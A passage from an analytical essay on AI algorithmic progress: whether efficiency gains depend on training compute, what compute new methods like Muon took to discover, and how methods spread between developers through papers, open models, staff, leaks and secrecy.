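Layer normalization and rotary encoding clearly helped in both models. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with the label "compute-independent". If the pattern is real, these methods help small runs more than large ones. The drop may instead be due to the fixed number of training steps, since both runs ended long before the models stopped improving.

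The results for the other group are harder to interpret. Multi-query attention and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral, which fits the theory but doesn't show that they become useful at larger sizes. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, it reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. Under the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention matters mainly because it makes a finished model much faster to run by sharing part of the attention calculation.

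Some efficiency gains don't show up in a count of operations. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. It saved almost no operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A developer renting a server by the hour gets that saving in full.

Evidence on the Transformer itself also suggests that "high compute" can be quite low by current standards. Sanderson and colleagues' lower figure of 20-fold comes from a 2017 comparison on machine translation, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival model trained with 7.7×10¹⁹. A server with eight H100 chips could complete that Transformer's training computation in well under an hour.

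### Newer methods and later stages of training

Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only through 2023, but later methods also matter to a developer starting now. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reviews some of the evidence on these later methods.

The gain from mixtures of experts may depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They used a constant 2-fold gain over dense models, but one later study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates conflict, since the larger gain is for the smaller run, but within each study the gain rises with compute. Small runs therefore gain less from this method than large ones, though a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP would still be a very large saving for a small run.

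Data filtering may instead help small developers more than frontier companies. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering improves results at low compute but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

It is unclear whether efficiency gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique behind most reasoning models, are smaller for small training runs. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. A model that almost never succeeds leaves almost nothing to reinforce, and Forethought cites work in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought considers strong scale dependence rather likely but found no conclusive evidence. Researchers have measured the gain as a function of compute for pre-training, but not for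 reinforcement learning. An experiment would also have to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training.

One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Forethought concludes that if efficiency gains are smaller for small training runs, a limit on compute would last longer than people had thought, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it calculates that with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the historical gain shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the time for efficiency to double rises from about 7 months to about 13. The size of this effect at 10²⁴ FLOP is uncertain because that limit is a million times higher than the compute used in the calculation.

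### What the experiments imply for small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that frontier developers have seen efficiency gains in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers have seen progress much closer to that of hardware. The first difficulty with applying this to real companies and universities is that the paper's "small" means as few as 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one server with eight H100s can usefully perform in under ten seconds. In a year, that server performs several times 1.3×10²² FLOP, the scale at which the paper estimates a 3,360-fold gain. An academic group with 5×10²³ FLOP is even further above that scale.

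Even a month on that server provides at least 3×10²¹ FLOP. On the fitted curves, a run of that size keeps over half of the scale-dependent gain available at 1.3×10²² FLOP. If the extrapolation is right, any developer with at least one such server already gets most of an efficiency gain that is a factor in the thousands. An error in the extrapolation would also weaken the case that small developers are at a large disadvantage. The finding that gains are smaller for small runs does apply to people who can afford only tiny runs, and to researchers who test new ideas in such runs.

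Both large gains have also been public for years. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction in 2022. Anyone who trains a language model now starts with both. They give frontier companies an advantage over a developer with a tenth or a thousandth of their compute only through the steeper slope, which makes each additional unit of compute worth more.

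The finding also implies that, for a developer whose compute stays constant, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM stops growing after the switch, so much of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023 won't be repeated. Future savings have to come from new methods, better data and later stages of training. This is a good reason not to extrapolate the older threefold rate. It has less bearing on MIRI's catch-up estimates of 16-fold or more, because those are based on models from 2023 to 2025, whose developers nearly all used Transformers already and knew of the Chinchilla result. Most of those gains must have come from something else, perhaps including newer scale-dependent methods.

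Better data is one possible source of efficiency gains for small training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. They allowed for a 3-fold gain from data, based on a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the same study claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new dataset. They also left out reasoning, which uses more computation when the model is run but which, by an estimate they quote, is equivalent to 10 times more pre-training compute. Epoch AI observes that models improved during the year before its survey without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

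DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with much less than frontier compute can still have enough to benefit from methods that Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent. Its training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they judge to be no better, took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. DeepSeek-V3 used a mixture of experts, while Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model. The two also differed in data and number format, so the elevenfold difference in chip-hours can't be attributed to the mixture of experts alone.

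Results for released models would be a better test, since they reflect data and all stages of training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues write that if gains depend on scale, capability at a fixed compute budget should rise faster for large budgets than for small ones. Their rough estimates show no steady pattern. Near 10²³ FLOP, capability rose by as much as 1.6 units a year. It rose by 0.1 to 0.3 units a year between about 3.5×10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, by 0.4 to 0.8 between 3×10²⁴ and 9×10²⁴, and by 1.2 near 4×10²⁶, though the last estimate rests on only three models. The researchers consider this method unreliable and say they have too few frontier models of very different sizes to test for scale dependence.

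### A model in which algorithms need compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out what strong scale dependence would mean for future progress. The usual assumption is C = A·T, where C now stands for capability, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. Better algorithms multiply the capability of every developer by the same factor. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

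C = min(A, T)·T

In this model, better algorithms raise a developer's capability only until algorithmic efficiency (A) reaches the developer's training compute (T). Suppose a small developer has 10 units of compute and a large one has 1,000. If A rises from 1 to 10, both become ten times as capable, and the large developer stays 100 times ahead. If A then rises from 10 to 1,000, the small developer's capability stays at 100, while the large developer's rises from 10,000 to a million. The large developer's lead grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold, and only more compute can help the small developer.

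The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual assumption is wrong. This claim is stronger than their own wording and too strong for an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Their measurements also show no hard ceiling like the one in this model. On their fitted curves, a developer with a thousandth of the compute gets about a tenth of the scale-dependent gain.

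The paper's other explanation is that researchers favoured large runs because compute was growing. This explanation is more favourable to small developers. If compute became scarce for a long time, researchers might find methods that make much better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

One result in the paper fits this more optimistic view. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. All of that reduction came after the Transformer was introduced, and individuals can now afford to train a model of this kind. Training time falls when code runs faster as well as when training takes fewer operations, and the paper doesn't separate the two. The rate is still well above the 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a developer paying for server time benefits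 from both.

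## Whether finding new methods takes frontier-scale experiments

If some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, small experiments can mislead researchers, who may discard an idea that only helps at 10²⁴ FLOP or adopt one whose advantage disappears at that scale. This is part of Epoch AI's argument that the companies with the most compute have an advantage in finding new methods. But many important methods took very little compute to find, and companies make important design choices from runs thousands of times smaller than the final one.

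### Spending on experiments

Companies spend far more compute on finding a training recipe than on carrying it out. The table converts Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of compute spending that goes to final training runs into dollars. "Everything else" includes generating data and training unreleased models as well as experiments.

| Company | Period | Final runs of released models | Everything else |
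|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI's spending in the last column is about 24 times Zhipu's and 41 times MiniMax's. The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers the share of its spending that went to final runs from 22.6% to about 12%. This understates the share for its other models because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

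Denain and Wu also looked for signs that followers can skip experiments. A company that copies what works should spend a larger share on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

A company with plenty of chips will test more ideas, including poor ones, so high spending doesn't prove that discovery requires it. The leading companies also used to manage with much less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. That is about twice the $216 million that Zhipu spent on research and development compute in the year to June 2025, and Anthropic's figure covers more than research.

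### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett counted the compute behind methods that had already proved useful. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. He traced both models back through their earlier versions and found 36 innovations in pre-training, including some that the developers cited only as inspiration. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100 runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

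| Innovation | What it does | Where researchers developed it | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | University of Edinburgh | 9×10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network architecture | Google | 4×10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Updates parameters | University of Freiburg | 1.8×10¹⁹ | Unknown |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales internal values | University of Edinburgh | 1.4×10²⁰ | 149 |
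| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's training state among chips | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | Stanford University | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The Transformer was one of the methods that took the least compute to develop. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced it, trained all its models on one machine with eight P100 chips, and a server with eight H100s could repeat that work in four to nine hours.

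Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so a researcher can check them in a few training steps. Some still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO is a method for training across many chips, and its developers used hardware with about six times the computing speed of eight H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a limit on compute. A limit set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

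This count gives every innovation the same weight, however much compute it saves. The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis took very different amounts of compute to develop. The Transformer would fit easily under either limit. The other gain is DeepMind's correction to the balance between parameters and data. To confirm it, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that run used about 6×10²³ FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s more than six years.

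Discovery has also become more expensive. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers also spent more money. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A single server would need more than ten years to perform that many operations. A developer with about 1,700 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could perform them in under two months.

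Part of this growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed, because those with faster hardware also used more operations. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

Barnett's totals leave out failed and preliminary experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and methods that closed companies never published. They also exclude post-training, such as reinforcement learning. The most serious omission is later testing in large models, because the case for frontier-scale experiments depends mainly on that step. Barnett therefore treats his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed.

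### How well small runs predict large ones

Optimizers are a good test case because researchers have compared them on models of many sizes. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has been the standard for years, and many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW does.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, using models of 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, which earlier papers often failed to do. In a widely copied recipe from GPT-3, changing only the learning rate (the size of each update to the model's weights) made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Many of the twofold speedups claimed for new optimizers therefore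 came from comparing them with a badly tuned older one.

With careful tuning, the best alternatives included Muon and SOAP, which treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. Their advantage over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0 on ten tests, compared with 67.2 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 runs, and it predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that is right, a company that trusted its smallest experiments would adopt a method that doesn't help at that size.

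*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that the advantage of such optimizers shrinks with model size, but other alternatives beat Muon in its tests. Wen and colleagues think most of this disagreement comes from batch size. The other team appears to have used one to eight H100s, on which small batches work well, while Wen's team used the equivalent of about 12 H100s, which needed larger batches to run efficiently. So even a modest difference in hardware can change which method looks best.

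#### Transferring settings between sizes

The shrinking advantage may partly result from using the wrong settings for larger models. Tuning a large model repeatedly takes too much compute, so developers tune a small one and adjust its settings by a rule. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out rules for several optimizers. They started from the existing method μP, which sets the learning rate so that each training step changes a layer's output by a similar amount regardless of the layer's width. With these rules, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage disappeared quickly when the rules were incorrect.

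Small mistakes matter this much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If L is the loss, C is compute and L is proportional to C^(−α), then for small changes:

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide the whole benefit of a better optimizer.

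Wen and colleagues also used formulas fitted to smaller models to choose settings for larger ones. At 1.2 billion parameters, they checked these settings against a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have had worse settings. That can't explain the whole decline, because the advantage had already fallen to about 1.3-fold in models they tuned directly.

Larger experiments count against the prediction for 7 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW when NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on trillions of tokens. However, NVIDIA used much more data per parameter than the forecast assumed, and larger batches of up to 100 million tokens, at which AdamW got worse. Large batches let a company divide a run among more chips, so part of Muon's advantage may appear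 only on large clusters, and a small developer without one wouldn't see it in its own tests.

For its own models, though, a small developer only needs a method that works at its own scale. If its final run will use 10²² FLOP, it can test ideas at 10²⁰, the same ratio as a frontier company testing at 10²⁴ for a run of 10²⁶. The difficulty of predicting frontier results mainly handicaps small developers that want to compete at the frontier.

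#### Choices of architecture and data

Companies that train large models rely on small runs. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, describes how the company chose the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. Moonshot trained test models with 1.2×10²⁰ to 9×10²⁰ FLOP. The final run took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, roughly 3,000 to 25,000 times as much. Doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the compute needed to run the model on long inputs by 83%, so Moonshot kept the smaller number. It also used small runs to choose the number of experts. Nobody trained the alternatives at full size, so these may not have been the best choices, but they were good enough for one of the strongest open models of its time.

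Small runs may be less reliable for choosing training data. In the study of data filtering that Forethought cites, the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, so a filter chosen in small runs could harm a large run.

Moonshot avoided this problem for one data method by testing it on an early version of Kimi K2 itself. It had a model rephrase reference texts, then measured how many factual questions K2 answered correctly after more training. K2 answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten rephrased versions. Continuing from a partly trained model takes much less compute than a full run, but the developer must already have a large model in training.

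### Muon from small experiments to a trillion parameters

Keller Jordan and six collaborators introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024. It came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. At each step, training produces a matrix of proposed changes for each layer, and a few directions usually dominate it. This matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of the directions. Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. It does this with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which take much less computation than finding UVᵀ exactly.

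The early evidence for Muon came from very small runs. Its download page, *Muon optimizer*, lists a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2, and a model that matched the largest GPT-2 using $175 of compute.

Moonshot then tried Muon in larger runs, and the gains diminished. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues explain that some of the model's weights grew until they risked exceeding the range that the 16-bit number format could represent accurately. The company solved this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. It also corrected for differences in the size of Muon's updates between matrices of different shapes.

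Moonshot measured the gain by training models of five sizes, from 0.4 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. By the 6ND formula, these ten runs took about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, or one to two weeks on a server with eight H100s. The three runs that demonstrated the weight problem and its solution, each with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, took about the same amount of compute. Moonshot also used compute to tune AdamW, but a patient researcher with one server could have done most of this stage.

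Muon's advantage over AdamW may be smaller at larger scales. In the fitted curves, loss fell with compute C as 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon and 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW. AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so Muon's advantage should shrink by about 8% for each tenfold increase in compute. A twofold gain would then be about 1.4-fold at Kimi K2's scale, although the exponents are rounded and the true figure could be well above or below that. *Muon* (2025), a separate study of models with latent attention and mixtures of experts, found a similar saving that grew slightly with model size.

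Moonshot's next test was too large to be practical on a single server. It used each optimizer to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with about 3 billion active parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Each run took about 1.6×10²² FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s two to five months. The Muon version scored higher than the other version on a math test (19.8 vs. 16.1) and a programming test (37.2 vs. 29.3), but slightly lower on a set of reasoning tasks. Moonshot continued training the Muon version to 5.7 trillion tokens.

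A new problem appeared in a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another rose above 1,000, which often makes training unstable. Moonshot had seen this less often with AdamW. To fix it, the company developed QK-Clip, which scales down the weights that produce these scores whenever a score exceeds a limit, which Moonshot set at 100. It then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

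This is good evidence that tests on small models can miss important problems. But solving these problems didn't take frontier compute. Kimi K2's final run used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, and the problem with attention scores appeared early in a run of a smaller model.

Later adopters had to do some experiments of their own. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that used Muon for most of its parameters but didn't need QK-Clip, because its architecture let DeepSeek control the attention scores directly. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, QK-Clip repeatedly shrank a set of shared weights until they approached zero. A published solution may therefore fail in a slightly different architecture.

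Muon's extra work can also cancel its benefit. The amount of computation in its matrix calculations grows with the cube of a layer's width. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon's update step took 26 times as long as AdamW's for a 7-billion-parameter model on four chips, and reduced this to four times as long. The paper attributes Moonshot's success with Muon partly to fortunate circumstances, including a model made mostly of small matrices and software that stored them conveniently.

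At small scale, the time Muon's updates take can outweigh its benefits. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared optimizers by training time and found that AdamW beat Muon on two language models, because Muon's updates took over half of that time. Moonshot reports that Muon usually adds only 1% to 3% to the time of a training step. Larger batches help explain the difference, since they spread the time each update takes over more tokens. A developer with one server therefore needs to measure training time as well as loss to tell whether switching to Muon would help.

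### Scarcity and the record of major advances

Some people expect companies with little compute to find more efficient methods because they have to. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, which saves memory when the model runs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same problem, so training doesn't need a second model to evaluate them. Frontier companies may also be more cautious, because a risky idea that fails in a large run wastes more money.

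Epoch AI nevertheless thinks compute-rich companies probably innovate faster, since Google and OpenAI made the major advances from the Transformer to reasoning models. These companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Their record is therefore weaker evidence that compute speeds up innovation, because a company that hires more of the best researchers would make more discoveries even if each one took a single server. Epoch AI concedes that these innovations may not have needed much compute, and Barnett's figures support this for the Transformer.

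Including smaller advances also changes the record. University researchers developed four of the six innovations in the table above, though Barnett chose those six as examples and they may not be typical. Of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so that share may be too high. A good deal of DeepSeek's efficiency thus comes from methods that other organisations developed, including some with far more compute.

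Reasoning models are probably the best case for the view that discovering new methods takes scale. Epoch AI considers them a possible exception to the rule that new methods rarely make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and OpenAI developed the first one. A model learns little from reinforcement learning if it almost never solves a problem, so early experiments on weak models might have shown nothing promising. Barnett's catalogue can't be used to test this because it excludes post-training. But DeepSeek introduced GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. The discovery may have required a capable base model, which a small developer can now download, rather than a frontier company's budget for experiments.

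## How methods spread through papers, open models, staff and leaks

A method can reach other developers through papers, downloadable models, staff who change jobs, conversation and theft. Most of these channels convey the main idea better than details such as the mixture of training data, the exact settings and what failed. Followers often have to recover those details with their own experiments.

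### Papers

Publication can spread a method very quickly. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon the year after the optimizer's release.

AI papers also tend to be less complete than mathematics papers, where a reader can check a proof from the text alone. Experimental results depend on code, data and settings as well, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) classifies 94% of 2024 papers at five leading AI conferences as experimental.

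Leading companies now share less of their research. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI, and that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. The Information (2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is urging academics to publish openly because frontier companies have cut back. Roughly Daily quotes an article in the journal Science with a headline describing top AI startups as "barely publishing their research".

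Researchers disagree about how much secrecy matters. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, said commercial pressure prevents companies from sharing some work as openly as before, which he called "a shame" but understandable. Albergotti took him to mean that secrecy slows progress, though Hassabis didn't estimate by how much. By contrast, staff at leading companies usually told Albergotti that people change employers so often that companies might as well publish.

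### Open-weight models and technical reports

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, because the model won't run without it. This lets Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compare the designs of the leading open models part by part. The weights don't show how the developer trained the model, so another developer that wants to copy the training method also needs a technical report.

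Some of these reports are detailed, but they mostly describe the methods that worked. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites analysts who estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other purposes, so the difference between the two figures isn't what DeepSeek spent to find the methods that worked.

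Training data is the most common omission. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of the downloads it analysed in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Buck and Anders also note, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that open-weight developers keep their data mixtures secret. They don't think this is very important, but they were asking what outsiders need to know to make AI safe. The omission is probably more serious for a developer that wants to train its own model, since better data was the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown of the falling cost of matching GPT-2. A developer that only fine-tunes a downloaded model benefits from the data without seeing it.

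Chinese companies still publish a good deal. DeepSeek released technical reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash in 2026, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes the small runs that informed its design choices. Epoch AI reports that several Chinese companies released open models after DeepSeek-R1, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed. Alibaba, however, has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others.

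### Staff and conversation

Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings cause trouble. But a recruit may know only part of a method, because companies restrict some information internally. Schneier, in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, criticises the belief that a lone genius can replace a whole team.

Most of the measured staff movement is between companies that already have a lot of compute. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere. Some well-known researchers have founded companies, and even a new company like this can afford far more than a single server. David Silver,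 who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started Ineffable Intelligence with $1.1 billion in initial funding.

Frontier companies also recruit many more people than they lose. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Epoch AI cites moves in both directions, including researchers leaving OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral AI and academics leaving universities for industry. Chinese researchers who go to American institutions mostly stay there, which limits what Chinese companies learn through hiring.

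Some information spreads without anyone changing jobs. Buck says he often hears about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him what seem to be important commercial secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness (2024) that people in San Francisco discussed such secrets at parties. Conversations can convey ideas but not thousands of lines of code, and they mainly help people nearby. Epoch AI notes that this kind of local exchange probably favours the compute-rich companies clustered around San Francisco.

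### Knowing that something is possible

A company can help its competitors just by announcing a result, because they learn that the goal is achievable and put more effort into reaching it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister first did.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of the best-documented cases. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew roughly how AlphaFold 2 worked, including that it used attention and predicted structures directly from sets of related protein sequences. It didn't know the specific architecture, training objective or training techniques, which DeepMind published the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

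RoseTTAFold nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, although its developers had little compute and limited information. On one measure of accuracy from a protein-prediction competition, it scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. A server with eight H100s could complete that training in one to two weeks.

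Reasoning models spread faster once the public knew about them. OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, so it kept the method to itself for about ten months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

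These are successful reproductions, so they provide little evidence about methods that nobody managed to copy. The delay is also longer when counted from the discovery. Q* existed inside OpenAI about 14 months before DeepSeek released R1.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Companies can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers, because the weights are a large file that most employees never need to copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that companies can't confine methods this way, because researchers need them for their daily work and they end up in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour, as they did with the general idea of reasoning models.

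The Transformer's core mechanism, attention, is simple enough to explain in a conversation, so a company's most important ideas aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. The 20 experts RAND consulted were most concerned about human sources, including employees who reveal information by accident. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as badly configured systems.

The main defence is to divide information so that few people know a complete recipe. At the strictest levels, RAND's framework includes isolated buildings, limits on travel and a ban on remote work. Such measures would slow research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects.

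In 2024 the US Attorney General announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because weights provide a working model, while a training recipe requires compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A developer that has these can also use the recipe to improve every later model. A recipe for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run has little direct use for a developer with a single server. Techniques for fine-tuning or prompting an existing model take far fewer resources to apply, and RAND's team warns that they could help small groups and even individuals.

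### How much leading companies keep secret

Aschenbrenner thinks a few secret methods could decide which companies and countries lead. He argued in 2024 that open models performed well because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Leading companies had since stopped, so he expected American companies to gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute, unless their secrets leaked. He believed they could prevent leaks because only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. Some trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour.

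Buck and Anders doubt that the companies have many such secrets. They point out that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, despite less compute and worse data. Buck's median guess is that working inside a frontier company is as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the employees he asked gave similar answers. His guess covers all information relevant to AI safety, and he considers algorithms the least important part of that, so it doesn't directly estimate a lead in methods. He also has better contacts than most small developers.

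Both positions are easier to compare in terms of time. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a developer that gets every method t years late needs gᵗ times as much compute for the same result.

| Delay | Extra compute at 3-fold a year | Extra compute at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| 6 months (DeepMind's embargo) | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| 14 months (Q* to DeepSeek-R1) | 3.6× | 15× |
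| 2 years | 9× | 100× |

Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. At that rate, companies would have to keep their methods secret for two to four years to gain an advantage of 10 to 100 times. The known cases suggest that secrets don't last that long. OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret for less than a year, and Buck and Anders say that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. A secret loses its value when a competitor discovers the same thing independently.

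Aschenbrenner predicted quick catch-up if security stayed poor, so seeing it doesn't entirely refute him. Some of the strength of open models probably comes from distillation, as Buck and Anders acknowledge, so it may also exaggerate how widely methods have spread. One reader, commenting on *How useful is the information you get*, argued that open models lag much further on tasks other than coding and agent work, and may have been trained on more test questions. Even so, a general lead of several years in methods looks unlikely on this evidence, though a lead of several months in one important method is quite plausible.

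### An estimate of shared and private progress

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much progress developers share. They collected the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

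ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

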